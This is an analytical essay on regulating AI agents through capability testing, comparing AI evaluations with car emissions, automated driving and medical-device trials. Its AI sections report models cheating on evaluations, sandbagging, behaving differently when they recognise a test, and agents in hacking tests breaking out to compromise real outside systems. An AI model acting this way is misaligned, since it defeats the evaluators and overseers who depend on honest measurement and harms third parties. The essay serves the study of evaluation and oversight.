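A developer may change a model without changing its name. The two versions of Claude Mythos Preview in the table were checkpoints, or copies saved at different stages of the model's development. The newer one did better on The Last Ones, though ten runs each are too few to be sure of the difference. It was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower. AISI concluded that ability can jump notably without a new release.

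Published figures can also change. gentic.news reported GPT-5.5's first result on The Last Ones as 2 of 10, while AISI later reported it as 3 of 10. A rule that referred only to "GPT-5.5" would leave it unclear which figure counts.

So a rule should name the exact checkpoint, the software around it and whether its safeguards were on. It must also specify what happens after an update. For a capability threshold, a regulator could presume that every later version of a restricted model still exceeds it unless the developer shows otherwise. It would be dangerous to presume that later versions still meet a minimum standard, because an update could remove an ability that users depend on. AISI found that newer models, although better on average, did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

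Naming a version is less useful for open-weight models, because anyone can download and modify them, including by removing the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Testing these models with safeguards off therefore comes close to measuring what the public can get, which is not true of GPT-6.2 Astra. Moonshot had announced an open-weight release of Kimi K3 before AISI and CAISI published their results, and in any case the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks in their tests.

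Downloadable models are becoming more capable. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October 2026, performs about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three newer and better-defended ranges, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither model completed the institute's hardest range.

### Whether separate testers agree

AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together and published one set of results, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Both ExploitBench and The Last Ones placed Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2 and well below the leading American models. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. On The Last Ones, they reached steps 17 and 11 on average. In ExploitBench's most serious category, running an attacker's own code, Kimi K3 succeeded on none of the 41 tasks, while the leading models averaged 20. CAISI called the assessment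 preliminary, partly because the way Kimi K3 was hosted limited which tests the agencies could run.

In July 2025 an international network of AI institutes published a joint exercise on testing agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the work on cybersecurity. The institutes concentrated on method because earlier exercises had shown that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes", as AISI put it. This finding is a good reason for a regulator to specify the method in detail, but it doesn't show how closely institutes' results agree when they all follow the same method.

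Testers who worked separately seem to agree more about trends in ability than about levels of ability. AISI and Irregular, each using its own private tasks, found that recent models could make good use of much larger budgets. AISI's doubling time for hacking is also close to the one it calculated from METR's results for software. Measured levels differed more, with GPT-5.6 Sol scoring 94% in Irregular's network simulations and zero on Zero Energy.

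None of this meets the test in the Chrysler case, which requires identical results under identical conditions. A second laboratory would have to run the same model on the same range to meet it. AISI keeps its narrow tasks private, which makes it harder for developers to train models on them but also stops outsiders from repeating the measurement. A regulator could solve this by giving the range to a second institute in confidence. Each institute would need about 42 runs to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 30%. At $85 a run, that would cost each institute about $3,600.

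## When a test score differs from the agent's ability

Two institutes could run the same model on the same range, get the same success rate, and both be wrong about what the model can do. The solution might have been in its training data, or the model might have held back in both laboratories. More runs would reduce random error but not errors like these, which bias every run in the same direction.

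The damage from a scoring error depends on the error's direction and on the type of rule. Suppose an agent that can do 60% of the tasks in some field scores 70%. If 65% is a minimum standard, a substandard agent goes into use, and its developer has no reason to complain. If 65% is a capability threshold, the regulator restricts an agent that doesn't need restricting, and the developer will soon look for the error. A score that is too low has the opposite effects. A regulator can therefore expect developers to help find errors that hurt them, but must look for errors in their favor itself.

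### Scores that are too high

A model's training data may include the test questions and their answers, which is known as contamination. A model that can answer 60% of new questions will score 70% if it has memorised a quarter of the test.

A model can also find leaked answers during the test. BrowseComp tests how well a model finds obscure information on the web, but its answers have spread through academic papers, blog posts and programmers' discussion pages. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains that a model can come across them in its search results. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and obtained the answers.

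Developers can tune a model to a test even if its questions never leak, by training it on similar questions until it does well in that format. This is harmless if the model also gets better at the real work. Fresh questions help reveal both tuning and contamination, but a lower score on them could also mean that they are harder, as may have happened with the rebuilt ExploitBench. A tester can check this by giving both sets to an older model, trained before the first set was published. If the older model scores 50% on each set, while the new one scores 80% on the old questions and 60% on the fresh ones, difficulty is unlikely to explain the drop.

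Cheating can raise a score even when no answers have leaked. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules, whether or not there is an intention to deceive. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and every model it checked tried to cheat without being prompted. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 tried in 14.1% of runs (67 out of 475), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often.

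These rates count attempts to cheat, so they don't show how much cheating would have raised the scores. If every attempt that AISI detected in GPT-5.4's runs had succeeded, and all of those runs would otherwise have failed, the model's success rate would have been 14 percentage points too high. The true effect of those attempts was probably smaller, but the automated monitor that counted them may have missed others. For its published results, AISI also reviews transcripts by hand to keep cheating from inflating its estimates, and as far as it knows, no successful cheat has gone uncaught. It doesn't publish the scores with cheating left in. Asking the models whether they cheated is unreliable, because they often didn't admit to it and described it as wrong less than half the time.

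A regulator has to decide in advance how to count runs in which the agent cheated. Suppose that out of 100 runs, 50 succeed honestly, 12 succeed by cheating and 38 fail. The success rate is 62% if cheating counts as success, 50% if it counts as failure, and 57% if the tester drops the runs with cheating. With a pass mark of 55%, the agent fails only if cheating counts as failure. For a minimum standard, it makes sense to count cheating as failure, because users need the agent to do the job within the rules. For a capability threshold, counting it as failure could hide an ability, since an agent that took a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task properly. The tester should close the shortcut and run the task again.

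Testers can also plant a few tasks that are impossible to solve honestly, so that any success must come from cheating. AISI once did this by accident when a setup mistake made an evaluation unsolvable, and the model's persistent attempts to cheat set off a security alert.

### Scores that are too low

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that even an honest success sets only a lower bound on ability. A failure like GPT-5.6 Sol's on Zero Energy may only mean that the tester didn't bring out all that the model could do. This problem, called weak elicitation, can occur without any dishonesty. Outside testers are especially prone to it because developers usually give them limited access, technical information and time.

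Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability. A developer could train a model to fail at certain subjects or, less blatantly, give the tester a version that is poorly prepared for the task. The model itself might also hold back. Brazilek and Ornament (2026), in *Plan B for Alignment*, cite recent results in which language models did worse on tests that seemed to be about safety than on those that seemed to be about capability. If that pattern is common, a regulator's tests could understate a model's ability, because they will nearly always look like safety tests.

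In December 2025 AISI published a comparison of ten methods of detecting sandbagging, run as a game between two teams of researchers. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed on purpose under certain conditions. The other team had to work out which models did so.

The second team could not reliably tell the sandbaggers from the honest models. Methods based only on a model's answers failed, because a sandbagger's answers can closely resemble those of a weaker model. Methods based on the model's internal activity showed more promise, but the first team could cause them to give wrong results. Further training was the best way to recover the hidden ability. After training on a single correct demonstration of the task, the sandbagging models performed at their full ability. But the same training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model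 had been sandbagging.

A regulator with a capability threshold may not need that proof. It wants to know the most a model can do, so it can use the score after further training, whatever caused the improvement. One demonstration is unlikely to teach a difficult skill from scratch. The method requires somebody to know a correct solution, which will be a problem if models can do things the testers can't. The sandbaggers in the game were models that people had trained to underperform, and a model that started underperforming on its own might respond differently to further training.

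Regulators can also leave a safety margin. According to Apollo Research (2026), the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires safety margins in decisions about acceptable risk, as well as elicitation that minimises the risk of sandbagging. If the dangerous level is a 50% success rate and testers think scores could be up to 15 points too low, the regulator can start restrictions at 35%. But no measurement establishes that 15 is the right number. Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, but lists that possibility among the limitations of its assessment.

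### A car that recognised its test

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting its diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test. During the test, the car stands on rollers in a laboratory, so its wheels turn while the steering wheel stays still. When the software detected signs like this, it switched on the full emissions controls. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

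The laboratory's instruments worked correctly, and a second laboratory would have got the same clean result. The fixed driving cycle made the test repeatable, as the court in the Chrysler case wanted, but it also made the test easy to recognise. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

From September 2017 the European Union required new car models to pass a road test as well. Traffic, weather and drivers vary, and portable instruments are less exact, so the EU at first allowed cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. It accepted a less precise measurement so that cars would be tested in conditions much closer to ordinary driving.

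Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to recognise emissions tests, and investigators could look for that code. A language model may learn to recognise tests from its training without anyone intending it, and inspectors may have no comparable code to look for.

The emissions test measured what the car did, and a product can behave better during a test than in normal use. Faking an ability is much harder. A candidate who drives unusually carefully because an examiner is watching has still shown that they can drive carefully. So, cheating aside, an agent that recognises a test can appear better behaved than it is, but not more able. It can also appear less able than it is, which matters most for a capability threshold.

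### Whether recognition changes the result

AI models now often notice that they may be in a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model follows its intended goals) in 96% of cases. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, June 2026) reports that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models.

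The 96% figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaved differently in any of those cases. A learner knows they are taking a driving test and may drive no differently. Anthropic tried to measure something closer to an effect by examining the model's internal activity for signs that it treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice. It found these signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of the size or direction of the change in behaviour. To correct a score, a regulator would need to know both.

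A tester can find out whether an agent behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested by changing only what it believes about the situation. The tester gives the agent the same tasks many times, adds a sign that this is a test to a random half of the runs, and compares the results. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this with a task that offers an opportunity to cheat. Telling Claude Fable 5.2 in one added line that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced its cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The earlier Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it.

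This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But about 34 runs of each kind would usually be enough to detect a drop as large as the one from 34% to 7%. Detecting a drop from 57% to 53% as reliably would take about 2,400 runs of each kind. A small experiment that finds no effect therefore can't rule out one big enough to move an agent across a pass mark.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its performance, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation made a large difference. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose shifted performance in opposite directions. Some of the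 models may have failed because they guessed the wrong purpose.

A regulator can't assume that an agent will always look better when it recognizes a test. A test could have made Fable 5.2 look more honest than it is, while OpenAI's tests made its models look less safe than they were in use. The effect has to be measured for each model and type of test.

The experiment is also less informative if the agent suspects a test from the start. If it already thinks it may be in a test in 96% of cases, adding a line that confirms this will change its behaviour little, even if the suspicion affects everything it does. The tester then needs a comparison in which the agent believes the situation is real. Records of real use can provide one, as in Hsu and Arnesen's study. A tester with access to the model's internals can also suppress the signals associated with recognising a test and run the task again,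 as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, agents in several hacking tests acted on computer systems belonging to people outside the tests. The environments therefore included more than the testers had described.

The boundary failed for different reasons. AISI had given its agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. Over four days in July, it found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two hacking challenges, according to a technical report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of AISI's 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5 were affected. AISI knows of no real-world harm.

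In four other incidents, an outside company had built the tests, and the instructions given to Claude models described the environment as a simulation without internet access. But a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet, and they gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic missed one of the four incidents in its first search of roughly 141,000 transcripts, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It later searched about 481 million and found no further cases as serious.

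Alspach (2026) reported in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* that two OpenAI models got past the company's restrictions on their network access and compromised four outside services. This is the hardest case for Lea's proposal, which assumes that a regulator can define the environment first and then measure the agent in it. When an agent is this good at hacking, how much it can reach depends partly on the ability the test is supposed to measure.

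Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated AISI's test to examine whether Mythos 5 attacked only because it thought its targets were simulated. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that they were, but its reasons were not valid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, and recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

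AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after its incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists three changes AISI made before resuming: tighter control of internet access, monitoring during tests, and a review of how it designs tests and their environments. Internet access is no longer standard in its hacking tests. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company moved training and testing of its most advanced models to offline environments and used its strongest models to look for weaknesses in those environments.

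These changes make the environment easier to define and the test easier to repeat, since the live internet changes from day to day. They also make the test less like a real attack, in which the attacker can look up software manuals and download tools. An agent that fails offline might succeed with those resources, so a regulator with a capability threshold would have reason to supply them inside the closed network. Someone would then have to decide which manuals and tools a plausible attacker would use.

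## Trials with a pass mark set in advance in driving and medicine

Regulators of cars and medical devices also have to decide how closely a test should resemble real use. They fixed the ability to be measured, the environment and the pass mark before testing began in both a United Nations rule for cars that drive themselves on motorways and an American trial of software that detects diabetic eye disease. Both set minimum standards, so the makers wanted high scores.

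### The operating domain

A car maker declares an operating domain for an automated system, meaning the conditions in which the system should work without the driver's help, such as road type, speed, weather and time of day. It doesn't have to show that the system can drive everywhere. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets outer limits on this domain for automated lane keeping systems, which control a car's speed and steering for long periods. Drivers may use them only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. A United Nations treaty record shows that the regulation came into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties. The regulation originally limited the systems to 60 km/h. Since January 2023 it has allowed up to 130 km/h, but only if the system can change lanes by itself when a driver fails to take over.

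This domain leaves out many of the hardest parts of driving, such as cyclists and oncoming traffic. The system must also detect when it reaches the limits of the domain, such as at a motorway exit or when the weather gets too bad, and prompt the driver to take over. If nobody responds, it must perform a manoeuvre that minimises risk, such as stopping. The manufacturer must list the types of situation that will trigger this prompt to the driver.

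### A simulated driver as the pass mark

Inside the domain, the system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Under the regulation's guidance, a collision is preventable if a simulated competent and careful human driver would have avoided it.

In a cut-in, a slower car moves into the lane just ahead. The simulated driver ignores the other car until it drifts more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its own lane, because cars normally wander that much. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g (about 7.6 metres per second squared).

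Suppose that the automated car is travelling 10 metres per second (36 km/h) faster than the car cutting in. The gap shrinks by 11.5 metres before the simulated driver starts to brake, and by another 6.6 metres while the car slows to the other car's speed:

distance needed = 10 × (0.4 + 0.75) + 10² / (2 × 7.6) ≈ 18 metres

This assumes the brakes reach full force immediately. Allowing for the 0.6 seconds they take to build up raises the distance to about 21 metres.

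The simulated driver could avoid a collision when the other car cuts in 25 metres ahead, so the guidance classes that collision as preventable, and a system that hits the car has failed. At 15 metres the simulated driver would crash too, so the collision is classed as unpreventable. The regulation still requires the system to avoid any collision it safely can, and its drafters expected automated systems to avoid some that people could not. The dividing line depends on the reaction time assumed for the simulated driver. If the drafters had allowed 1.5 seconds before braking instead of 1.15, the driver would have needed over 24 metres, and collisions after cut-ins starting 21 to 24 metres ahead would have counted as unpreventable.

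The binding part of the regulation has a simpler rule for cut-ins. It applies at the moment when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 metres past the lane marking. The system must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is longer than:

closing speed / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

At 10 metres per second this comes to 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. This is shorter than 21 metres mainly because the measurement starts later. The rule applies only if the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, during which the gap shrinks by 7.2 metres, so the gap was at least 19 metres when the movement became visible. A tester can apply this formula with instruments and no discretion, as the court in the Chrysler case wanted.

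The guidance leaves more room for judgement because it includes a second simulated driver that predicts the other car's path and brakes in proportion to the risk. An approval authority may take guidance from either simulated driver, and the two can give different results on whether a collision was preventable.

### How careful the simulated drivers are

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, compared both simulated drivers with real ones. They used 38 near-crashes in which a driver had braked to avoid a car cutting in, all from a study that had recorded more than 3,000 American volunteers. They reconstructed each event without the volunteer's braking and let each simulated driver respond instead. With no response at all, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a crash.

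The first simulated driver braked in 34 of the 38 events. It braked later than the volunteer in 27 of them, with a median delay of half a second across the 34, and it crashed in three. The second never crashed, but it braked earlier than the volunteer in 28 of the 38 events, by more than two seconds in five of them.

All three crashes happened when the other car moved across quickly. The first simulated driver waits until the other car has drifted far enough and then always takes the same time to react, while real drivers seem to react faster in more urgent situations. The regulation doesn't explain why it uses these values.

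The comparison slightly favors the volunteers, because a near-crash is by definition an event in which the driver avoided crashing. But only three of the 685 events the researchers sampled from were crashes, so this probably made little difference. Two-thirds of the drivers in the sample were under 35, and there is no reason to think they were unusually careful. A careful and competent driver should have done at least as well. Olleja and colleagues conclude that a system approved by comparison with the first simulated driver could be dangerous in traffic, and that a person might not be able to match the second.

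### What the scenarios leave out

The guidance covers three scenarios: a car cutting in, a car leaving the lane and revealing a slower or stationary one, and a car braking suddenly ahead. Both simulated drivers can only brake, although a person might swerve. The braking figures assume good grip. With half the grip, the first simulated driver would need about 25 metres in the example instead of 18, before allowing for the time the brakes take to reach full force. The worked charts stop at 60 km/h, less than half the speed the regulation now allows.

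Other parts of the regulation fill some of these gaps. A separate rule covers pedestrians who step into the road, and approval also involves track tests, drives on public roads and an audit of the manufacturer's safety documents. Overall, the risk must not be higher than with "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". Three braking scenarios can't establish that, partly because they don't show how often each situation arises. A system that handled every cut-in well could still be riskier than a human driver if it left such large gaps that other drivers cut in far more often. To judge overall risk, the authority has to rely mainly on the manufacturer's documents and its own spot checks.

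### Newer driving rules

The UN's rules for driverless cars rely even more on documents. Its vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A manufacturer must present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system poses no unreasonable risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists simulation, track tests and real-world tests as the evidence required, along with monitoring once the cars are on the road. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the drafts relied more on the manufacturer's own safety management, according to a session report on the same site.

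Relying on a safety case makes sense for a car that may have to drive on city streets, where nobody could write a formula for every situation. But it requires the regulator to use judgment, so two authorities could reasonably disagree about the same safety case, whereas under the cut-in formula they must reach the same decision if they have the same measurements. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), welcomed the rules but described them as a beginning and not as "the definitive validation of this technology".

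Britain is developing its own test under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which requires an automated vehicle to be capable of driving itself safely and legally. Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) explains that ministers will use a statement of safety principles to help judge this, and that the principles must aim for at least the safety of "careful and competent" human drivers. The government began consulting on ten draft principles in June 2026 and plans to lay a final version before Parliament in 2027.

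British law already judges human drivers by the "careful and competent" standard, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, but the standard has no numerical threshold. The draft safety principles break it down into behaviours under five themes, including anticipating hazards and adapting to road conditions, according to the UK government's *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*. Somebody still has to decide whether a vehicle anticipated a hazard well enough, much as a driving examiner does. The safety charity RoSPA warned that human driving varies with experience, impairment and conditions, so a comparison with people in aggregate can hide important differences.

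The principles' second aim is for roads in Great Britain to be safer with these vehicles than without them. A car can meet one aim without meeting the other. Suppose that over the same distance careful drivers have 6 crashes, average drivers have 10 and an automated car has 8. Replacing average drivers with the automated car would make the roads safer, but the car would still crash more often than a careful driver. A car with only 6 crashes would meet the first aim, yet it could still increase the total number of crashes if people who used to take the train started travelling in it. Checking either aim directly would require crash records, which build up only once the cars are in use.

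### The IDx-DR trial

Diabetes can damage the retina, and this damage is a leading cause of blindness among working-age Americans. Doctors can treat it if they find it early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended. IDx-DR, a system from the company IDx, analyses photographs of the retina and reports whether a patient has more than mild damage, without a doctor interpreting the images. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR in April 2018, its first authorisation of an autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine.

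The evidence came from a 2017 trial described in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). IDx paid for the trial, and the lead author was a director and shareholder of the company. But an outside firm locked the system before the trial and kept IDx from altering it or seeing the results until the data were final.

The researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary-care sites. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Certified photographers then took more detailed images with a different camera. Three expert readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded these detailed images, and their majority grades served as the correct answers.

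The trial had pass marks for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the system detects) and specificity (the share of people without it whom the system clears). The researchers had discussed both with the FDA beforehand.

| Measure | Pass mark | Result | 95% confidence interval | Values the formal test had to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% | Below 75% |
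| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% | Below 77.5% |

The system passed on both, but the last two columns show that "at least 85%" can refer to either the measured sensitivity or the true sensitivity. The measured sensitivity was 87.2%, but the true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 82%, and the formal statistical test only had to show that it was above 75%. The trial had 198 patients with the disease and would have needed roughly 890 for a result of 87.2% to rule out a true value below 85%. Abràmoff and colleagues say that the pass marks reflected the number of patients they expected to enrol as well as regulatory requirements.

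The sensitivity also depends on how one counts patients without a result. The system could not get good enough images from 33 patients, ten of whom had the disease, and the main analysis left all 33 out. Counting those ten as missed would lower the measured sensitivity to about 83%, below the pass mark, while counting them as caught would raise it to 88%. Counting them as caught is reasonable if clinics follow the instructions to retest or refer anyone who gets no result.

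In 1,000 patients like those in the trial, about 240 would have the disease. The system would miss about 30 of them and send about 70 people without the disease to a specialist. An unnecessary visit takes time and money, while a missed case could lead to someone losing their sight, which is a reason to set a higher pass mark for sensitivity. The missed cases were mostly less serious, since the system detected all 16 patients with the most advanced form of the disease.

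An almost identical system had achieved 97% sensitivity on a set of images in the laboratory. Harder test conditions could explain the drop to 87% in clinics. The clinic staff were beginners, the patients were less selected, and the readers in Wisconsin had better images than the system did, so they could find disease that its images did not show. A regulator relying on the laboratory figure would have expected the system to miss 3% of cases instead of 13%.

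### How intended use fixes the environment

The FDA authorised IDx-DR only for a stated intended use, which limits the software much as an operating domain limits a car. According to Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, which reproduces the FDA's decision summary, health care providers may use it to detect more than mild retinopathy in adults who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. They must take the photographs with a Topcon NW400 camera. These limits closely match the conditions of the trial. The authorisation covers the software and this camera together, because the software with another camera would be a different system.

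A lane keeping system has to detect when it is leaving its domain, but with IDx-DR the clinic is responsible for choosing suitable patients.

The intended use also narrows the ability being tested. A specialist who examines a retina for diabetic damage may also notice signs of glaucoma. Eleven people in the trial had an enlarged optic cup, which can be such a sign, and IDx-DR flagged only five of them. This doesn't count as a failure because the system isn't meant to detect glaucoma, as its label warns clinics. But a patient screened by the software instead of a specialist could lose the chance of having those signs noticed.

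A separate study of 24 people tested repeatability, and the system's outputs agreed 99.6% of the time across different operators and cameras of the same model.

The FDA did not make the 85% a general rule when it created a category for later products of this type. Manufacturers have to test under the expected conditions of use and report sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, but Innolitics lists no minimum for either. The FDA can therefore accept a different balance between missed cases and false alarms in another product.

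### Systems that change

Locking the software made the trial easier to interpret, but companies want to improve their products afterwards. IDx had to provide a protocol specifying how large a change would require a new application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) extends this idea to AI devices generally. A developer can submit a plan that describes its intended updates, how it will train and test them, and what results they must achieve. If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make those updates without applying again. Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* explains that an update needs a new application if it isn't in the plan or fails to meet the plan's criteria.

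A device maker could plan to adapt its software to a second camera and commit to releasing the new version only if it reached 85% sensitivity on new patients. This sets a pass mark for a version that doesn't exist yet. The approach works less well if the product runs on another company's language model, because that company could update the model in ways the device maker never planned for.

### Devices with open-ended uses

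The FDA asked about this problem in an August 2026 discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which can produce new text or images in response to almost any request. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency asked how device makers could detect and respond to changes in someone else's model, for instance through contracts or technical controls. The agency also made clear that the manufacturer has to evaluate the finished device, not just the model inside it.

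Generative devices are harder to test than IDx-DR, which takes four photographs as input and gives one of three outputs. The FDA has traditionally relied on testing a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but it wrote that the range of both for generative devices "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

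According to the FDA's announcement, the paper suggests assessing competency using an approach loosely modelled on how doctors train and qualify. A device would first go through benchmark tests, and then a clinical study would confirm that it performs as intended. The amount of evidence could depend on how much the device does by itself and how serious the consequences of an error would be. Covington reports that the agency also asked whether more uncertainty before a device goes on sale could be acceptable if the maker monitors it closely afterwards.

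A medical licence covers far more situations than any exam, but examiners know from experience which abilities go together in people. A doctor who can diagnose a rare disease can almost certainly read a dosage correctly, but it is unsafe to infer the same of an AI model.

None of this is policy yet. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes itself as a basis for discussion only, and comments closed on 19 October 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* counts about 1,450 AI devices that the agency has authorised, apparently none of which use generative AI.

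### Why the method works here

Lane keeping and retinal screening both have a narrow goal. The car has to stay in its lane without hitting anything, and IDx-DR has to answer one yes-or-no question. The harms, a collision or a missed case of eye disease, are also well known, and testers can recognise them. Regulators therefore already agree on what an error is and can debate how many to accept.

Both fields use human performance as a comparison. The simulated driver represents, imperfectly, what a good motorist could do. In the IDx-DR trial, expert readers supplied the correct answers. In three earlier studies of ordinary examinations, ophthalmologists detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same grading standard. Those studies involved other patients, so they don't prove that IDx-DR is better than a specialist, but they make the 85% requirement look reasonable.

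Testers can often compare a general-purpose agent's work with a human's too, such as its legal research with a lawyer's or its code with a programmer's. Its harms are known in some areas, such as hacking, although experts disagree about how much harm a given score implies. But it clearly lacks a narrow goal, because its users choose the goals after it goes on sale.

A regulator can set the goal for a general-purpose agent by licensing one use at a time. An agent that reads retinal photographs could go through the same trial as IDx-DR, and the licence would cover only that use. This is slow, since the IDx-DR trial needed 900 patients to answer one question about one disease, but it seems reasonable for uses where mistakes are serious.

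Relying on a product's intended use doesn't work for capability thresholds because, unlike clinics, criminals have no good reason to respect the label. A model that can break into company networks can be used for that even if its developer intended it for writing software.

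## Evidence from real use

IDx-DR missed more cases in clinics than a near-identical version had on laboratory images. The gap could be wider for a general-purpose model, because the outcome also depends on what people ask it and what they do with the answers. A regulator can measure that by running a field experiment, in which some people have the system and others don't, or by waiting for records of ordinary use.

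### Novices in a laboratory

By mid-2025 the best language models were outperforming experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. If those scores carried over to practical work, a novice with a chatbot might learn to make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that tested this possibility with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks that summer, participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions to work, without an instructor, on the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and carried a gene that makes cells glow green.

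In a randomized trial of 153 people, 77 could use the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three, a difference that was not statistically significant.

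The trial measured novices working with a model, whereas a written test measures the model itself, usually with questions that experts have phrased in technical language. Novices may not know what to ask or how to recognise a bad answer, and the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the second task. Two in five of the people with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

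Even so, the models may have helped. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others (p = 0.059), and they succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial was too small to answer its main question because far fewer people succeeded than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, and specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27% in a survey. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, the trial would have needed about 320 people per group.

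A regulator could conclude that these models probably didn't multiply a novice's chance of success on such tasks by more than about 2.6, but it would still have to decide whether a 2.6-fold increase is tolerable. It couldn't apply the result to trained biologists or to the models of late 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5 while the trial was still running, and the results came out six months after the last session. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst-case estimate.

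### Programmers who won't work without AI

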